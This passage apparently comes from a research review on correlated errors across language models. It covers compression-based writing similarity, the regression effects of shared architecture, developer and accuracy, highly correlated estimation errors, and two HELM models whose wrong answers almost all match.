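Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether differences in how 38 models write predict which pairs share more errors than expected by chance. They estimated chance agreement from the errors of all the other models, to account for wrong options that many models choose. They measured similarity in writing by how much better two models' answers to open-ended prompts compress together than separately, corrected for length and character frequency. On all ten benchmarks, pairs that wrote more differently tended to share fewer errors, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and differences in meaning. The correlation is weak, but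 the prompts were unrelated to the benchmarks.

### Common descent, common data or equal skill

Two models may be close because one descends from the other, because they trained on similar text, or because they are equally good at the test. Kim and colleagues used regression to try to separate some of these causes. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points and a shared developer by about 7, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by about 1 point. On HELM, accuracy added about 5 points and a shared developer about 2, so the relative size of these effects depends on which models and questions one compares.

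The effect of shared training text is harder to isolate because developers seldom publish their training data. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models for rough numerical estimates and found that their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme cases. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others, which is evidence against descent as the main cause. Similar training text could explain the shared errors, but so could misleading questions. Mistakes in the answer key could also produce them, although removing the suspect items made little difference.

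Extremely similar answers are more informative about whether two models are related. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got about 22% of the questions wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those shared misses. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. Equal skill can't produce this match, and similar training data almost certainly can't either, so the models probably share an origin. The answers alone don't show which model came first, or whether both came from a third.
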